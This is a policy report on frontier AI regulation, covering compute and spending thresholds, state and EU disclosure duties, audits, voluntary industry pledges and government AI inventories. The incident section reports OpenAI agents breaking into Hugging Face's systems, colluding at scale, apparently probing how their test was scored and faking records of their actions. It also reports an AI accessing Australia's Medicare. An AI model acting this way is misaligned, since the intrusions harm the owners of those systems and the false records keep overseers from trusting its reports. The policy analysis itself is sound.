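The bill also uses "entity" without defining it. Elsewhere it refers separately to conduct by an "individual", which suggests that the drafters meant organisations and that a person working alone might not count. The definitions make no exception for universities or public bodies. A public university has plenty of revenue, but it would need to spend a billion dollars on AI in three years to reach the middle tier.

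Anthropic proposed a different combination in a framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The company has privately shared a draft bill based on the framework with members of Congress, and that draft may use other figures.

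| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test | Who can be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10²⁵ creates a presumption | None | Natural and legal persons, public authorities, agencies, other bodies |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for most duties | A "person" |
| New York RAISE Act (amended), Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Individuals not excluded by the word "person" |
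| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue *and* AI spending for the higher tiers | An "entity" |
| Anthropic's June framework | "Very large" models | AI revenue *or* research spending | The largest developers |

Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model, spends $20 billion in three years and earns almost no revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act it stays in the lowest tier, because a developer moves up only if it has both enough revenue and enough spending. Anthropic's framework would cover the laboratory based on its spending alone.

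### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 18 November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

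On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewritten version, but the full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The thresholds could still change. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must start again.

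The biggest known change concerns preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Because the clause refers to AI developers generally, it could also have stopped states from covering developers too small for the federal rules. Under the November outline, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A state that set a lower threshold could argue that its law was more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether it was.

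The July text allows the Commerce Department to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not to lower them. The official in charge must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they make smaller training runs more capable. If a much smaller run became dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to it. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's compute threshold in response to such advances.

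### Why almost no individual reaches the thresholds

A simple formula gives the approximate training compute of an ordinary language model:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C is about 6ND.

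For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of one of Meta's Llama 3 models, this gives:

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is 63% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and about 6% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. With the same amount of data, a model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach the American one. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, which matches the figure Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That puts it above the EU threshold but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California law.

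Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models N is the number in use. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, which helps explain why its total training compute is below even the EU threshold. The formula omits most of the extra computing that developers now do after the main training run.

An individual's computing power is far below these thresholds. Eight graphics cards that each sustained 100 trillion operations a second would perform about 2.5 × 10²² operations in a year, roughly 1/400 of the EU threshold and 1/4,000 of the American one. Renting chips doesn't help much. If a data-centre chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million, and reaching the EU's 10²⁵ about $14 million. Reaching the EU's lower threshold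 of 10²³ would cost about $139,000, which a rich hobbyist or an online group could conceivably pay.

Most individuals fall outside these laws because they don't meet the numerical thresholds, so no legislature had to adopt a principle exempting hobbyists. The EU's definition explicitly includes natural persons, and California's wording almost certainly does too. SB 53's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier comes closest to such a principle, but it concerns companies rather than individuals.

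This makes the exclusion rather accidental. The exclusion applies both to someone who fine-tunes a model on poetry and to someone who removes its refusals to help with weapons, because both did very little training. It could also disappear without much debate, since legislators who lowered a compute threshold to cover efficient companies might also cover individuals they had never discussed.

### The case for regulating large entities

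Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should regulate the large organisations that build models instead of using the models themselves as the trigger. Their sample definition covers "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. An individual who spent that much would be covered on the same terms as a corporation, so this approach doesn't exempt individuals as such either.

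Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, around the time of SB 1047's veto. Many people had expected the next leading model to be much larger than the last. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Such a model often does better with more computing power while answering, and a threshold based on training compute does not count that power. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

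They also argue that training compute is becoming hard to define. When thresholds first appeared, the usual view was that the initial run used about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, observers estimated that later training used 10% to 20%. Developers now use models to generate training data, and legislators have to decide whether that compute counts. When a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the developer repeats some of the work. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of its use might count as training.

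States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in New York but not in California. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training records to catch them, which would do little for safety. Bullock and colleagues consider compute easy to measure and verify, but their 2024 paper came out in the same month as o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism fits the newer methods better.

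They argue that a capability trigger has a different flaw, because it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities that would bring them under the law. They also point to risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging a company's security or a thief stealing its methods. A law aimed at the organisation can cover those too. They compare this approach to American financial regulation, which often covers whole institutions because their products change quickly.

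A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that a split would be easy to notice because so few firms work at the frontier. They also accept, as a compromise, a law that covers a developer's wider conduct once it trains one large model. SB 53 already does some of this, since it requires large developers to describe their security and internal governance as well as their models.

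Their criticism of compute thresholds is persuasive, but spending is also a proxy, and efficient training weakens both kinds of threshold for the same reason. At the rental price assumed above, the compute to train Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million. Moonshot must have spent far more on staff and failed experiments, but a competitor that copied its methods could conceivably build a similar model for much less than $1 billion a year.

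### When small developers have dangerous models

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. They are sceptical of generic tests of the developer, such as headcount, because a young company with few employees can build a very capable model, while a large company in another industry could meet a headcount test without posing much risk. Among measures of cost, they favour compute, preferably combined with another measure.

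This objection applies more strongly to SB 53's revenue test than to the $1 billion trigger, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. A supermarket chain might earn $500 million, but it would not spend $1 billion developing such models. Both tests could still miss a small company with a very capable model.

Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing its threshold. For example, a rule about harm to the public might depend on how many people use a model, which would leave out a dangerous model that only one person runs. They also want governments to be able to update a threshold and to replace the measure behind it if that measure stops working. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise its existing thresholds is much narrower than this.

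Falling costs make the objection more serious. If a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, then at the pace Epoch AI measured, a model with similar abilities might run within about a year on a home computer whose owner might have no revenue or research budget. California's legislators anticipated part of this in SB 53's findings, where they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

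Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate in such a world. They argue that rules for large developers would still be necessary, because the newest systems would carry their own risks and someone would have to study them first. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models might become necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, which can be done without knowing who has the models.

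By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, including its thresholds, though only the legislature can change them. According to the AGORA text, the department must consider whether people can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders can fairly easily identify a company that rents thousands of chips for months, but they have almost no way to check what someone has made by fine-tuning a downloaded model in private, even though that person may know exactly.

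## What companies must disclose and who checks it

A company above the thresholds must publish and report a lot about its models, but it writes most of this material itself. One example would be a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that sells a frontier model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU in early 2028, when all four sets of rules should be fully in force.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Some of its duties start in January 2027 and the rest in January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The EU's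 duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | Sent to the Commission, with a public summary if needed |
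| Report at release | Published | Published | Published, with machine-readable risk summaries | Full report to the Commission, public summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None in this law | Safety staff | Staff and contractors, under a general EU directive |
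| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 | No annual audit, but the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A government laboratory that trained the same model would probably have no obligations under the New York or Illinois laws, because both define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. In Illinois, this definition takes priority over the broader one in the state's general statute. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

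### The safety framework

The company's first duty is to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

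The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. New York and Illinois copied the list almost word for word, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail", which should make it harder for a company to publish generalities.

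All three states require a company to follow its own framework, so breaking a promise in it violates the law. But the company chooses what to promise. For example, it has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess its models, but no state sets how often these assessments must happen or how much access the outsiders must get. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

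The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) regards this as the main flaw in current rules. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This seems right for the three states. The EU comes closer, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. But under the Code of Practice, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission would have to show that they were too lax.

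### The report at release

When the company releases its model, it must publish a transparency report. The report has to give some basic facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Most large developers already publish a "system card" with each model, and they can include all of this information there.

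The three states also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This may matter more than the list of contents, because even a company that chooses to reveal little can't claim that its tests found nothing dangerous if they did.

None of this applies to a model that the company keeps for its own use, because the report is due only when a third party gets access. The public may know nothing about a company's strongest model for months, even if thousands of copies are working inside the company. This omission is serious because an internal model carried out most of the agents' attack activity in the Hugging Face case. To address it, the states require large developers to send officials a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal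 use. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule as long as it informs the state, while in New York and Illinois, officials have to agree to the change.

The EU's regulator gets more information from companies. A company that has signed the Code sends the Commission's AI Office a full report on the model and its risks around the time of release. It also has to give the office technical documentation on request. The public gets a summary of the training data. SB 53 does not require this summary, but a separate California law already makes developers post documentation about their data.

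### Incident reports

California requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours after the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU Code sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

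These deadlines apply to fewer events than one might expect. The three states count four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

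Only the last of these lets officials hear about a near miss. Under these laws, a company doesn't have to report the theft of its model weights if nobody has been hurt yet, although that is when a report would be most useful. A company whose AI agents break into a stranger's computers and steal files may not have to report that either.

The narrow definition keeps companies from sending every strange output to the small offices that the states have assigned to this work. But a definition could include break-ins and thefts of model weights and still exclude strange outputs. The California Legislature partly did this in another chapter of the same law, where the whistleblower rules use a wider definition that includes the theft of a model's weights if it leads to property damage.

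### Employees who report a danger

A company might miss an incident or decide that it doesn't qualify, so SB 53 also protects employees who disagree. It forbids frontier developers to punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to directors each quarter.

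The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with suitable authority inside the company. This part of the law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, or who warns the public on X as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026.

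Illinois has similar whistleblower protections. New York's legislators removed theirs, along with a requirement for outside audits, from the RAISE Act before it became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees there depend on general state law. The EU relies on its whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors and sometimes protects people who go public.

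### The outside audit

Illinois is the first state to require someone outside an AI company to verify what the company discloses. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The audit then works roughly as follows:

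1. The auditor compares what the company did with what its framework and the law required.
2. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the framework.
3. The auditor writes a signed report that describes any material deviations, explains them and recommends improvements.
4. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

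The audit is a meaningful check on whether a company keeps its promises, but a much weaker check on safety, because a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. It covers only the section of the law on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor need not look for incidents the company should have reported to the state.

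The company also keeps some control over the audit. It chooses and pays the auditor, and it can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying. There are good reasons to stop an auditor from taking away trade secrets or instructions for a cyberattack, but an auditor without notes will find it difficult to defend a critical finding that the company disputes.

It is also unclear who will do this work. Malackowski and Malackowski complain in their column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the law requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist". They note that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. ARI agrees that there is no market for independent checking yet and wants the government to do it until one develops. Illinois has instead given the market until 2028 to develop. Nonprofits such as METR have the technical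 skill but only a handful of researchers, and they would need more staff to audit every large developer each year.

Two California bills from 2025 approached this problem differently. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm from its model. That would give companies a strong reason to accept outside checks, but a victim could lose a case because a private certifier had been careless. ARI opposes giving companies this kind of protection in return for complying with a federal law, and the same objection applies to a state certificate.

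The EU Code asks signatories to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if they cannot find qualified evaluators, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Unlike the states, the EU also has a regulator that can test the model itself.

### Penalties and enforcement

If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue breaks its safety framework or hides an incident, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, an amount the company takes in about every 26 minutes. New York and Illinois allow the same maximum for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million.

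A fine could still matter to a company that was about to sell shares or wanted a government contract, because it would mean a court had found that the company broke a safety law. But the money alone would not deter the company. Illinois charges even less, $1,000 a day, for failing to file the yearly disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its main owners.

Smaller frontier developers must still provide the basic release report and incident reports, but in all three states the main penalty clause covers only large developers, so a prosecutor would need another law to fine smaller ones.

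The three state laws also don't let officials order a company to improve its safeguards or stop offering a dangerous model. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. In this report's terms, the states have mainly required transparency and added some accountability, while the EU has also created oversight.

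### What only officials see

The public can read the frameworks, the release reports and, from 2028, the redacted Illinois audits. The most revealing documents go only to officials. California and Illinois exempt incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the state from public-records requests. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries.

The public instead gets yearly reports that combine and anonymise the incidents. These start in California in January 2027, in New York in 2028 and in Illinois in 2029. With so few large developers, officials may have to leave out almost everything interesting to keep a company anonymous. The California Legislature argued that releasing the individual reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold an account of an unfixed security flaw, but a less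 convincing one a year later, once the company has fixed it.

A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But SB 53 doesn't give the state an automatic right to read the original. In Illinois, too, the company sends officials the redacted audit report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who reads the full version. An attorney general would probably have to open an investigation and issue a subpoena to see it.

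### Voluntary promises

Companies have also made promises that no law requires. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

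An embedded evaluator works inside a company with continuing access, rather than testing a finished model for a few days. The evaluator could watch a model during training and internal use, the stages where the state laws require the least public disclosure. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, of an institute that supports mandatory audits, who thinks oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, occasional visits will miss more and more. The weakness of embedding is that evaluators depend on the company for daily access and may come to see its staff as colleagues.

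The White House accord came two weeks later. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent it from hacking into systems.
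- An internal team verifies that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff and auditors and makes sure that someone acts on them.

These promises go beyond California and New York law by including an outside assessment. But Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor and sets no common test. The four commitments also have no timetable or penalty, and the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, with no duty to publish them. The signatories agreed to meet and develop shared standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

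A voluntary promise can acquire some legal force. If a company writes its embedded evaluators or its accord commitments into its California framework, it must honour them or risk a fine. The FTC could also treat a public promise as deceptive if the company never meant to keep it. So one way to judge these pledges is to check whether they appear in documents that legally bind the company.

Congress may eventually require some of this. According to AP, the leading proposals in early December included continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, but legislators had not agreed on what to include in a final bill.

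### Whether companies have become more open

The most systematic measure of openness in the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover what a company discloses about how it builds its main model, the model itself, and the model's use and effects after release.

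The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how their models affect people after release.

The fall is partly due to the researchers changing many of the indicators and adding companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM's score matters more, because it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The index can't show whether the new laws work, because it measures how much a company discloses rather than how safe its models are, and it came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. At most, it shows that companies left to themselves did not steadily become more open.

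### Anthropic's pause commitment

Companies can also drop voluntary promises when they become burdensome. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

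Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company would do little good if others continued. The developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, and a careful company could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that it could not meet some of the strictest security standards alone. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

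The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. People had relied on the pledge because it would bind the company when stopping was against its interests. ARI claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their safety commitments over the past two years. ARI wants stricter laws, so it has an interest in emphasising such cases, but Anthropic's change fits the claim.

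State law would have let Anthropic remove the pledge even if it had been part of the company's California framework, as long as the company published the new text and a justification. The law does make such a change visible, and Anthropic explained its decision in public. Whether that is enough depends on how customers, employees or legislators respond.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

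Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take outsiders to learn that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

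The outside reports added substantial information. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be working separately. It also concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. Nobody outside OpenAI could have established either point without access to the transcripts, and that access was brief and at OpenAI's discretion. Hugging Face's announcement was the only early disclosure that didn't depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

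It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. There were no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has claimed damage anywhere near $1 billion. The best argument that OpenAI had to report it rests on the clause about models that deceive their developers, since METR found agents that had faked records of their actions. OpenAI could reply that the faking was small-scale and didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. If OpenAI did file a report, the state would have kept it confidential, so the public can't tell how OpenAI or the state read the law.

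News of the second incident took longer to reach the people affected. The incident involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Even 10 days is well over the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow for incidents they cover, and the delay may also have exceeded California's 15 days.

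Those deadlines would probably not have helped Australia. Access to a health insurance system doesn't meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident unless it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or the model deceived its developer in the way the definition describes. When an incident qualifies, the company normally reports it to state officials. Unless lives are at imminent risk, none of the three laws requires the company to warn anyone else, including the organisation whose systems its model entered.

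## What governments must disclose about their own use of AI

Public bodies have their own disclosure duties, though they owe little under the laws that make AI companies publish safety frameworks and report incidents. They mostly have to say what they use AI for, rather than describe a model as the company that built it would. A tax office that buys a chatbot may have to list it publicly, explain its purpose and assess its effect on people, but a defence ministry that uses the same model to choose targets usually has to publish nothing.

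### Inventories of AI use in the United States

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a December 2020 executive order, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The current instructions are in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf. Each agency must update its inventory at least once a year and post a public version on its website.

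Agencies also have to identify "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Deciding who gets a benefit would normally count, but summarising meeting notes would not. Before relying on a high-impact system, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects and give people a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in a particular case, but the agency must then publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. The memorandum does not require the agency to publish the impact assessment.

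Two other memoranda deal with buying AI. M-25-22 covers contract terms, such as who may use the government's data. M-26-04, from December 2025, implements President Trump's order that AI in government be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It requires agencies to obtain documents from suppliers of language models, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Agencies have no general duty to publish these documents.

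Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses for 2024, over twice as many as for 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at 11 agencies and found that their reported uses had risen from 571 to 1,110. Some of that growth may come from fuller reporting rather than more AI. In an audit published in December 2023, GAO found gaps or errors in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it reviewed. A separate audit found that the Department of Homeland Security had listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity, one of which was not AI. The inventories that GAO examined all predate the current memorandum, so the audits don't show how well agencies comply with it.

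Enforcement stays mostly inside the executive branch. OMB can press an agency to complete its inventory and GAO can recommend that it do so, but neither can fine the agency. Members of the public generally cannot sue over an OMB memorandum. Each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, and the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to compile these inventories.

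### The UK's register of algorithmic tools

British public bodies fill in a common form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government then publishes online. A department has to explain why it uses a tool, who is responsible for it, what data it relies on, how officials use the output and what could go wrong. The completed form is often more useful than an American inventory entry because it describes how the tool fits into a decision.

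The government made the standard mandatory for its central departments in February 2024 and later extended it to some agencies that deal with the public. The standard covers tools that interact directly with people or significantly influence decisions about them. But the requirement is government policy rather than law, and there is no fine for ignoring it. Departments can also withhold details for reasons similar to those in freedom-of-information law, including national security.

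Early results were poor. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no central department had registered a tool since the standard became mandatory. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The National Audit Office had surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 32 were already using AI. Some of those tools would have been outside the standard, and departments have published more records since, but in January 2025 the register was still missing a lot of the government's AI use.

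### European rules for public bodies

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as deciding on benefits, assessing asylum claims or helping the police evaluate evidence. Before a public body starts using most of these systems, it must write a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which sets out who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will supervise the system and how someone can complain. It must also register the planned use in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment.

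The full assessment goes to a national regulator, while the public can read most of the database. Police, immigration and border authorities register their use of AI in a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. So the public gets the least information about the uses most likely to lead to someone's arrest or deportation, although an outside body still receives some.

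Public bodies do not have to do any of this until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and they have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. There are therefore no compliance figures yet.

Article 99 of the EU's AI Act lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine its public authorities, so a city council could face a large fine in one country and none next door. The EU's data-protection law leaves member states the same choice, and under it Germany largely exempts its authorities from fines while Ireland caps the fines at €1 million. The EU's own institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million for using a forbidden AI system and €750,000 for other violations. A company can face up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue for a forbidden system. Limiting fines on public bodies makes some sense, because a fine on a public hospital takes money from patients. A regulator's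 order to stop using the system, or a court judgment for the person harmed, is probably a better remedy.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities and private actors working for them, and lets each country choose how to deal with other private actors. Countries that ratify it must adopt "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements, ensure that people can challenge serious violations of their rights, and report periodically to a conference of the parties. The treaty contains no fines and creates no common register or court. The United States was among the first signatories, but the treaty binds only countries that ratify it.

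### What the national-security exclusions leave in place

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses them. A private contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence agency is therefore exempt, as is the agency. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government could not escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security as its reason for making telecoms companies keep customers' data. The wording of Article 2(3) appears to rule out a similar judgment under the AI Act.

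The word "exclusively" does set a limit, since the Act covers police use of a military system for ordinary crime. But outsiders would first have to learn about that use, and the government that called the system a national-security tool controls most of the evidence.

The Framework Convention similarly excludes national defence altogether and does not require countries to apply it to the protection of national security. Countries are still supposed to respect human-rights law and democratic institutions in their national security work.

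Military and intelligence agencies still face some oversight under other rules. In the United States this takes three main forms:

- Classified briefings inform a few legislators. The president must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members. Legislators cannot publish what they hear or freely consult an outside expert about it.
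- Internal directives set rules that officials can enforce on each other. A Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them. Forethought points out that the department could rescind it at any time, and that no specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI.
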